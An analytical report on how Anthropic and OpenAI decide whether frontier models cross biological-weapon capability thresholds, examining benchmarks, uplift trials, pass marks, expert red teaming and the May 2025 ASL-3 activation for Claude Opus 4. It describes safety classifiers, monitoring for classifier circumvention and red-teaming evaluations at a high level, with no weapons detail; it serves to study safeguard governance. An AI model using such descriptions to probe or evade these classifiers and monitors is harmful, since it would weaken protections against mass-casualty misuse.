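# Weight given to qualitative expert judgment in frontier biological safeguard decisions

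## Capability thresholds, heightened protections and who decides

Before releasing a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI systems test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If it might, they add heightened protections: stronger misuse filters, closer monitoring, limits on access, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere). They base the decision on numerical evidence, mostly scores on sets of questions and tasks, and on the judgment of specialists. In what developers call expert red teaming, these specialists probe the model in open-ended sessions and report what dangerous help it gives.

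It is hard to tell from outside how much the specialists' judgment counts. The best-documented decisions come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic first applied its heightened protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI applied its own to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, in July 2025. In 2026 Anthropic had to assess its Mythos models against a higher threshold. Each company made its decisions under a written policy that sets out what the company has to show and who judges whether it has shown it, but leaves almost entirely open how to weigh the evidence.

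### The thresholds of 2025

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that requires stronger protections once a model reaches it, or once the developer can no longer rule out that it has. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI safety non-profit METR counted twelve developers that had published safety policies with such thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

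The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The detailed appendix of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, says a model crosses this threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. The earlier summary table uses "significantly help" instead, and refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" the weapon. The change from "or" to "and" matters because a model that helps with only one stage would meet the appendix's definition but perhaps not the table's. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) repeats the broader wording.

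OpenAI's counterpart is called High. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with basic technical training in a relevant field, and this is enough for them to make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same people could have done without the model, and researchers call this difference uplift. OpenAI set the baseline at unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compared against the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialist knowledge at the start. Both companies also have a higher threshold, which concerns state programs at Anthropic (CBRN-4) and novel agents or full automation at OpenAI (Critical).

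No test directly measures "significantly assist" or "meaningful assistance", because that would require giving novices a model and seeing whether they end up with a weapon. Developers can instead run an uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model on a safe substitute task, or a question set that samples the relevant knowledge. Even a perfect uplift figure would not settle how much uplift is significant. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in its footnotes, saying "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that the comparison with 2023 "is hard to make in practice". The company kept a list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger measures but treats it as sensitive, so the public can see only the word "significantly". A month after the Claude Opus 4 release, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) likewise acknowledged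 that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would go about making a weapon. Someone has to judge whether a given set of results amounts to significant help, and specialists contribute to that judgment.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Rule-out evidence shows that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in evidence shows that it is above. If the evidence shows neither, the model's status is undetermined.

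Many tests can provide evidence that a model is safe but cannot establish that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer ordinary questions about laboratory procedure is unlikely to coach a beginner through a weapons project, so a poor score is decent evidence of safety. If the model answers every question, the beginner may still lack the materials, manual skill or patience to succeed. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, "but passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". As models improve, they pass more of these tests, which removes reasons for confidence in their safety without proving that they are dangerous.

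Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the side of safety. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, the company had to do four things:

- make a compelling case that it had mapped the likely threats
- produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw the skills out, using a version of the model without its safety training
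- forecast informally whether further training would change the result before the next round of testing

If Anthropic could not show this, it promised, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". According to a footnote, there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic cannot rule out the risk. Applying protections on that basis is a precautionary activation. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less explicit, but in 2026 OpenAI described the same practice. It said that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

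The argument for the rule is that an unnecessary filter irritates scientists and takes engineering time, while a missing one could contribute to mass deaths. OpenAI rejected the option to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. One objection to the rule is that almost nothing about a capable model can be ruled out with confidence, so protections will eventually be required whatever the evidence.

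A cybersecurity case shows a model going from undetermined to meeting a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that test results "in addition to expert assessments" had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

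The rule also sets a lower bar for alarming testimony than for reassuring testimony. A worried specialist only has to undermine the case that the model is safe, without proving that it is dangerous, while a reassuring specialist has to help support the whole case. But once a model has done well on the tests where a poor result would have ruled out a threshold, specialists' reassurance may be most of the remaining evidence for treating the model as below that threshold.

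### What the protections are and what they cost

Anthropic calls its package of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan what users type and what Claude writes and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic said it also uses slower monitoring to detect attempts to get around the classifiers, pays bounties of up to $26,000 for working ways to do so, and has outside firms watch forums and black markets. The security measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state thieves from stealing the model's weights, but they don't cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic. OpenAI has similar safeguards, with human reviewers backing up the automated monitors, account suspensions, and referral to the police in egregious cases.

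Some of these safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists. OpenAI announced that it would give the general public high-level answers on dual-use subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, but not the step-by-step instructions or help with troubleshooting at the bench that a working biologist is likely to want. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide for exceptions. Anthropic lifts its real-time filters for some users after manually checking that their organization is legitimate and handles information securely. OpenAI planned fuller access for vetted institutions and repeated that promise in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists trust-based access among the safeguards. Researchers outside such institutions are likely to be limited to the cautious default.

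### Who decides

In 2025, Anthropic staff compiled the test results, outside evaluators' findings and the argument for safety into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, received the report and decided whether to deploy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Before deploying, the two had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

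Experts could contribute to this procedure first as testers, whose findings informed the report, and then as reviewers of the report. Their role as reviewers was limited, because Anthropic generally sought feedback to improve its methods for next time and nobody outside the company had a veto. On "high-stakes issues", however, the two executives would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding.

OpenAI first runs every covered model through automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. It then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.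 Leadership appoints the group's members and may act without it, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

### How the evidence combines

Neither company published a formula or any weights. OpenAI wrote that a threshold finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and that independent expert opinion, if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it, is "one part" of what the group reviews. But the order of steps implies a ranking. If the automated scores stay low, the group may close the matter without hearing from any red teamers. The specialists' deep dives are officially meant to validate the automated findings. An outside commentator pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals".

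Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue an affirmative case, because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". This reason is fair, since tests in this field become outdated within months and a fixed weighting would have locked in bad ones. But terms like "strong evidence" and "compelling case" can fit nearly any mixture of scores and impressions, so an outsider who disagrees with the result cannot point to a rule that the company broke.

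Newer texts have not closed the gap. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining its reasons in a post (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere labels CB-1 and CB-2. The first still uses the phrase "significantly help". Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risk from its models taken together. In-house specialists draft it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and the trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. The company wrote that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In a February note on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it had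 already admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold for automated AI research "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The same difficulty applies in biology.

OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that its 2025 framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, and the biological tier in the new governance document repeats the High definition almost word for word. The company judged Astra under the Preparedness Framework in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision is under way. Who does the assessing is also in dispute. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI replied that the team remains.

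### Four roles for expert testimony

The policies do not say how much weight expert judgment should get, so its influence has to be assessed separately for each decision. Expert testimony is decisive if it changed the outcome, and supporting if it agreed with other evidence that was sufficient without it. It is overridden if the company heard it but did not follow it, and post hoc if the company cited it only after making its choice.

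Expert judgment is decisive when the outcome would have been different had the experts said the opposite. Suppose a model's scores are high enough that the company can no longer rule the threshold out, and the red teamers are also alarmed. The company would probably apply the protections even if the red teamers were calm, because their reassurance is not enough by itself to rule the threshold out. Their alarm therefore plays a supporting role. Now suppose the scores are low but the red teamers are alarmed. If the company applies the protections, and would not have done so had the red teamers been calm, their alarm was decisive. When the opposite testimony would not have changed the outcome, the other three roles can be distinguished by which way the testimony pointed and the order of events.

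How much expert judgment mattered depends on which decision is being considered. A company can switch on protections without declaring that a model has crossed the threshold, so the same expert report might be decisive for the protections and irrelevant to the declaration. Companies also seldom describe what they would have decided on other evidence, so readers have to infer this from the reasons the companies gave, from what the policy would have required based on the scores alone, and from dates. OpenAI did commit to publishing its reasoning for each major deployment, along with any other context about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy".

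## Expert judgment inside the numerical tests

Expert testimony and test scores overlap a good deal, which makes it harder to tell which of these roles the experts played. Specialists choose what a biological test covers, write the questions, supply the human scores that a model has to beat, and often mark the answers. A company that relies on a test score is therefore also relying on expert judgment, much of it given before anyone had seen what the new model could do. That timing is an advantage, because nobody can adjust a question or a pass mark to suit a result that does not exist yet. But the experts who mark the answers, and whoever interprets the marks, make their judgments after the model has taken the test.

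### Choosing which steps to test

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and developers test models on only some of them. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic said that estimating a model's skill across the whole process was too complex. It looked instead at bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck.

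Specialists don't fully agree on where the bottlenecks are. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally thought that tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down) matters, but some suspected that people overstate it as a barrier. If those doubters are right, a model could do badly on a test of tacit knowledge and still help an attacker a lot.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides the process into five stages, from the initial idea to release of the biological agent, with questions about each. OpenAI wrote these questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. They also built a multiple-choice test limited to areas where they expected a lack of tacit knowledge to slow people down. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit whose tests several developers use, has a test on human pathogens.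 According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), biosecurity experts selected the pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

Both companies also chose to prioritize biology over chemistry. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI used its biological results as the indicator for both biological and chemical risk, because it considered biological threats potentially more severe.

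### Writing the questions and rubrics

Anthropic's test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions, written by Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that because the questions are private, readers can't tell whether a good answer requires recalling a fact or working out a plan, or how much technical detail it needs. The paper recommends publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed.

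The format of the questions can matter as much as their content. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, often with an image to interpret. The model picks one correct answer in the easier version, while in the harder version it must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the easier version, where it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. Reed and colleagues reported that when SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

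Rubrics, the lists of points that graders look for in longer answers, can also mislead. In two long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science, the model works through a multi-step design problem. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on the first task, just above the mark of 0.80. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 0.77. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small sub-steps that earn points, and concluded that the lower score did not reflect a loss of ability. This is plausible, since Mythos 5 did well on most of the other tests, but it means that Anthropic relied on its reading of the answers over the score.

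Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and a program scores the results. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it planned to retire this test because the scoring might reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically.

### Setting the pass mark

On the 33-question test, Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, meaning at least 27. For the long virology tasks, it set two marks. A score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, so only one of the four scores fell outside the middle range. Anthropic accurately described Sonnet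 4 as "below our rule-in threshold", but the model was also above the rule-out mark on both tasks, so the company needed other evidence to justify releasing it with ordinary protections.

The system card does not explain why the figure is 80% in either case. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) similarly could not tell where the pass marks for Anthropic's uplift trial came from. Anthropic had also not published the rubric behind the scores.

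Anthropic could not find a sensible pass mark for SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which are about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms and serve as a weak stand-in for designing new weapons. There was no human baseline yet, only a guess by SecureBio's researchers that experts would score about 10%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. Anthropic decided to treat a score close to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a new model was not much more dangerous. It acknowledged that with this method, models could cross a threshold through a series of small increases in capability, none of which looks large by itself.

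Opus 4 averaged 45% on these questions. Taking its best answer from 30 attempts at each question would have raised the score by 36 points, to 81%. Anthropic preferred the average because it assumed an attacker would have no way of knowing which of the 30 answers was correct. That assumption seems reasonable for a novice, but perhaps less so for a team that could check answers in a laboratory.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that none specified what evidence would have led to a different overall conclusion.

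### Supplying the human baseline

Most of these marks depend on a comparison with people, so it matters who took the test and how. For the 33 questions, Anthropic used an experiment from summer 2024 with three groups: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. Beating the experts on a question means doing better than that group did.

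The expert baseline on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test is 22.1%, which is low for people with doctorates and internet access who answered only questions from their own sub-areas. The model has to answer questions from all the sub-areas, so the comparison favors the humans, and a model's win is more impressive. Anthropic stressed in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that models were in some cases outdoing specialists "on their own turf".

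OpenAI reported a baseline of 40% for the 350 virology questions it got from SecureBio. The gap between 40% and 22.1% is probably due more to the answer format and the choice of questions than to the experts' skill. Because of this gap, a claim that a model "beats expert virologists" needs to specify the version of the test.

OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has two human baselines: 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, and 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. Every model OpenAI tested beat the first baseline, but none beat the second. The right baseline depends on what help an attacker could get without the model. A novice who might at best persuade one biologist to help is already better off with the model, while the second baseline is more appropriate for someone with access to a whole group of experts. On a separate test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols,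 which 19 scientists with doctorates also took, the choice of baseline did not affect the result because every model scored below both the median expert (42%) and the consensus (54%).

### Grading the answers

Outside experts graded answers to the 33 bioweapons questions by hand, using a rubric for each question. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the human experts on 17 questions, while the older Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. Anthropic did not take this as evidence that Opus 4, its most capable model, knew slightly less about biological weapons than Sonnet 3.7. It said the test had "low scoring reliability" because humans did the grading.

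A stricter or more generous grader could easily produce a difference of one question, so the scores can't rank these models. But graders would have had to misjudge ten questions to turn a pass at 27 into a score of 17, which is hard to attribute to ordinary disagreement. The result was therefore some evidence that Opus 4 fell short of expert knowledge, though it is difficult to say how much. Anthropic did not publish its graders' rate of agreement, which McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report.

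OpenAI gave the rubrics for its long-form biorisk questions to a version of its o1-preview model without safety measures, and this "autograder" scored the answers. OpenAI checked its marks against those of "a trusted biosecurity expert", then used the expert's feedback to adjust both the rubric and the autograder.

An autograder can mark thousands of answers far more cheaply than a panel of specialists, and its marks should also be more consistent. But its standard comes largely from Gryphon's rubrics and one expert's corrections. If that expert tends to overlook a kind of error, or gives too much credit for fluent answers, the autograder is likely to repeat the mistake in every test it marks. A second expert would have shown how much two specialists differ. OpenAI did not publish how often the autograder agreed with the first expert. It reported that ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at every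 stage, and concluded that models with web access seemed able to combine risky information from all five stages.

### Deciding what a saturated test means

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer help to tell them apart or to rule anything out. Whether a test is saturated is partly a matter of opinion. In May 2025 Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because models had passed the human baseline. A month later Ho and Berg called it the only common public test that was not saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score.

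Under Anthropic's stated rule, a model reached the test's threshold by scoring at least 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had already reached it, and Anthropic had released that model without ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both passed the threshold too, but only Opus 4 received those protections, so passing the test can't have been enough to trigger them.

There is a reasonable case for treating the result this way, since a question set like this can help show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has crossed one. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on this test was some evidence that models could help amateurs, because the questions are difficult and depend on tacit knowledge. They were still reluctant to infer real uplift from multiple-choice questions. Someone has to decide how much concern such a score should raise, and the 22.1% mark does not help with that decision.

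The mark was still 22.1% in 2026, when Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. By then Anthropic had stopped reporting other biological and chemical tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It had also dropped the creative biology questions, which it said expert red teaming had superseded. Anthropic said of catastrophic risks in general that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests. It was left with methods such as collecting staff reports, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

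A commentary on a later release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, described the evaluations for the higher threshold, CB-2, as "largely vibe checks". The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* called for new automated tests to reduce dependence on a few experts. Such tests would help, mainly because many specialists could contribute and other people could check the questions in advance, but specialists would still have to decide what to ask and what counts as a good answer.

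### Reports, surveys and scored rubrics

Expert red teaming has no answer key, and companies have recorded its findings in several forms. For Opus 4, Deloitte's specialists wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase risk. Anthropic set no threshold for this exercise. A free-form report is useful to executives because it addresses the decision they have to make and can explain where the model helps and where it fails. But without a threshold set beforehand, executives can cite a report that describes serious help at one step and serious mistakes at another to justify either decision.

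OpenAI had seven experts try ChatGPT agent and complete a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. A company can use such ratings to compare one kind of task with another, or one model with the next if the experts and tasks stay similar. But OpenAI published no score at which protections would apply, and different experts may give the same performance different scores.

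In a separate exercise, OpenAI had specialists from the contractor Signature Science rate their sessions with the model directly against OpenAI's risk thresholds. The specialists rated no session Critical. These ratings give the safety committee a finding in the policy's own terms, but the contractor's staff have already done much of the interpreting.

By 2026 Anthropic was scoring uplift with a rubric that described each grade from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model gives specific, usable information and saves an expert meaningful time. A 4 means that it offers rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could provide. Anthropic said publicly that it would treat a median grade of 2 or more as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, must give a 4.

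Rules like these commit a company to an interpretation before the next model arrives, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. They also determine how much weight dissenters get. One alarmed expert can't move the median much, but a third of the panel is enough to raise concern about CB-2 even if the other experts are unconcerned. The grades don't show why experts disagree. When three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a 0. Someone would have to read the experts' comments or talk to them to find out whether the third had seen a weakness that the others missed or had not got much out of the model.

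## Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 got the ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, the ordinary protections Anthropic had used for its earlier models. The activation was precautionary because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not concluded that the model was. Anthropic said it had also decided in advance to apply the protections whether or not testing showed a need for them.

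### The decision after Sonnet 3.7

The evidence on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was already mixed. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that people using a version of the model without safeguards wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Outside contractors averaged 50% with the model and 24% without it, and Anthropic employees averaged 57% and 27%. One employee scored 91%, but nobody produced a convincing plan without critical failures. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, which was inconclusive as to ASL-3.

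The specialists who tested Sonnet 3.7 also disagreed. Some thought it made too many critical errors for anyone to complete the whole process with its help, while others pointed to notable improvements in parts of the process. Deloitte's staff concluded that the model did not warrant ASL-3.

Under Anthropic's procedure, the Frontier Red Team tests a model and writes a report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then critiques. The results for Sonnet 3.7 were complicated enough that the two teams went through several rounds of comments. Anthropic settled on ASL-2 for that model but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

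According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after the launch of Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger protections on its "next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections to be ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to need practice in running and refining them, reasons that do not depend on how Opus 4 did in testing.

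Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, has a slightly different chronology. In it, the company wrote that it had anticipated at the launch of Sonnet 3.7 that it might activate the protections, and that it "proactively decided" to do so in the lead-up to releasing Opus 4. If this version is more accurate, early results from Opus 4 could have influenced the decision. If Anthropic had already decided after Sonnet 3.7, those results could at most have led it to reverse the decision.

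The preparations are more consistent with the earlier date. Anthropic had run a bug bounty in which outside researchers tried to bypass the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. The security measures included more than 100 separate controls, which a company can't install in the last week before a launch. The decision was also easy to reverse in principle, since Anthropic said it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

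### Testing Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic tested several versions of both models during training, including helpful-only versions, which have no refusal training. Some versions did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers an internal report with the highest score any version achieved. It also consulted outside experts on the final results. The evidence that mattered most for the biological threshold came from an uplift trial, the long virology tasks and Deloitte's red teaming.

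The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte's staff graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

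Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, but published little about the participants' backgrounds. For a related trial on acquiring a virus, Anthropic used groups of eight people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology. Anthropic did not state whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude.

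The control group averaged 25% ± 13, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13. Anthropic divided each assisted average by the control average to get uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants made critical errors in their plans.

In the two long virology tasks, each model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for a complex process. Claude Opus 4's improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came mostly from designing molecular sequences. Anthropic scored the models based on five attempts, which tends to give higher figures than an average attempt. This was a cautious choice, and the opposite of the one it made for the creative biology questions.

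Deloitte's specialists spent three days testing various scenarios in extended conversations with the standard and helpful-only versions of the models. They noted that Opus 4 posed "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the path to a weapon. They also noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented "many actors" from succeeding.

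| Evidence | Marks set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | the same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Deloitte red teaming | none | similar to Sonnet 3.7 | more risk in parts of the process, critical errors in others |
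| Protections applied | | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

### How much the uplift ratio could establish

Opus 4's result in the trial was 2.53, on the acceptable side of the lower threshold, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That was a reasonable reading, because the trial was small and the ratio is sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and the Opus 4 group had still averaged 63%, the ratio would have been 2.8.

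Anthropic did not define the "± 13". It could be a standard error, which measures how far a group's average is likely to be from the average of a very large group. It could also be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differ from one another. The uncertainty in a ratio follows approximately from the uncertainties in its two parts:

relative error of the ratio ≈ √[(error of assisted score ÷ assisted score)² + (error of control score ÷ control score)²]

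If 13 points is a standard error, the ratio's relative error is √[(13/63)² + (13/25)²], or about 0.56. Multiplying by 2.53 gives an error of about 1.4, so the ratio is roughly between 1.1 and 3.9.

If 13 points is a standard deviation, the standard error is 13 divided by the square root of the group size, which is between 4.1 and 4.6 points for 8 to 10 people. The error in the ratio then falls to between 0.45 and 0.5, giving a range of roughly 2.0 to 3.0. The acceptable ceiling of 2.8 is within the range either way.

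The 13 points are more plausibly a standard deviation than a standard error. If they were a standard error, individual control scores in a group this small would have a standard deviation of about 37 to 41 points. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 25 can vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100, which is hard to believe when every plan in the trial contained critical errors.

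On the more plausible reading, and ignoring all other sources of error, a much larger trial would have had roughly a 30% chance of putting Opus 4 above the limit of 2.8, and about a 2% chance of putting Sonnet 4 above it. So the actual trial separated the two models, but it was only weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the limit.

The trial may have been unable to reach the upper mark, a ratio of 5. Ho and Berg pointed out that, with the control group at 25%, the assisted group would have had to score 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and a ratio of 5 would have required a control score of 20% or less. In that case, the trial could not have ruled Opus 4 in by its ratio, although Anthropic described rule-in evaluations as typically involving uplift trials.

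The system card has an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which Anthropic also left undefined. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain from using the model divided by the assisted score. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5 (since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8), and the highest possible value in this trial was 0.75, as it was for the plain difference between the two scores.

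A third possibility is that Anthropic meant the assisted group's average score. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had preregistered an 80% average as a sign of ASL-3 capability. If the 0.8 comes from that rule, the threshold was attainable, and the group using Opus 4 fell 17 points short of it.

The thresholds of 2.8 and 5 originally came from an analysis of what uplift in a "real-world" trial would mean. Anthropic adopted similar thresholds for written plans to be conservative, because writing a plan doesn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because nearly all unaided novices would presumably fail in a real project, so a helpful model could multiply their success rate many times over. The rubric for written plans gives partial credit, which raises the control group's score to 25% and leaves much less room for a high ratio. A ratio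 under 2.8 on paper is therefore less reassuring than the same ratio in a real laboratory would be.

Specialists also had a large influence on the ratio through the rubric. Sonnet 3.7's ratio was originally about 2.1 but fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop of almost 0.6 is about twice the distance between Opus 4's ratio and the acceptable ceiling. If the update lowered Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the old rubric would have given it about 3.5. Outsiders can't check this, and the new rubric may well be better, but decisions about how to award points for a plan could have moved Opus 4 from one side of the ceiling to the other.

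### What the red teamers added for Opus 4

In its published reasons, Anthropic cited Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" on some of its tests. It also said that some of its outside red-teaming partners ("several" in the system card) had found that the model performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

This testimony is striking, and people who have tested many models are well placed to notice a jump that question sets miss. But Anthropic did not name the partners, say how many there were or explain what the difference was. A model can differ from all earlier models and still be well below a threshold. Readers would need to know, for example, whether the partners meant that Opus 4 could keep a long project on track or that it gave correct advice where earlier models had been wrong.

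Deloitte's findings are more specific but mixed. The wording differs slightly from the previous release, when Deloitte found that Sonnet 3.7 made errors that "would have prevented real-world success". For the new models, it found that errors would have prevented success "for many actors", which leaves open that some might have succeeded. Anthropic published a clear overall verdict from Deloitte on Sonnet 3.7, but for Opus 4 it published only the finding that risk had increased in some areas and errors continued in others.

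If all of these specialists had been unconcerned about Opus 4, Anthropic would still have had one virology score above its rule-in threshold, another in the undetermined range, and an uplift ratio too uncertain to rule anything out. It would also have had a standing plan to protect this model and safeguards ready to use. It would almost certainly have activated ASL-3 anyway, so the expert testimony was only supporting evidence.

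If Anthropic committed to activating ASL-3 soon after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, it arguably cited experts' impressions of the finished Opus 4 to justify a decision it had already made. Calling this post hoc may be slightly too harsh, because Anthropic still had to determine what it could claim about the model, and the red teaming was part of the evidence for "cannot rule out". Expert opinion may have had more influence on the activation earlier, when some specialists saw notable improvements in Sonnet 3.7 and the company began to expect that the next model would be close to the threshold. But Anthropic attributed that expectation to its weaponization tests and the general pace of progress, without singling out the specialists.

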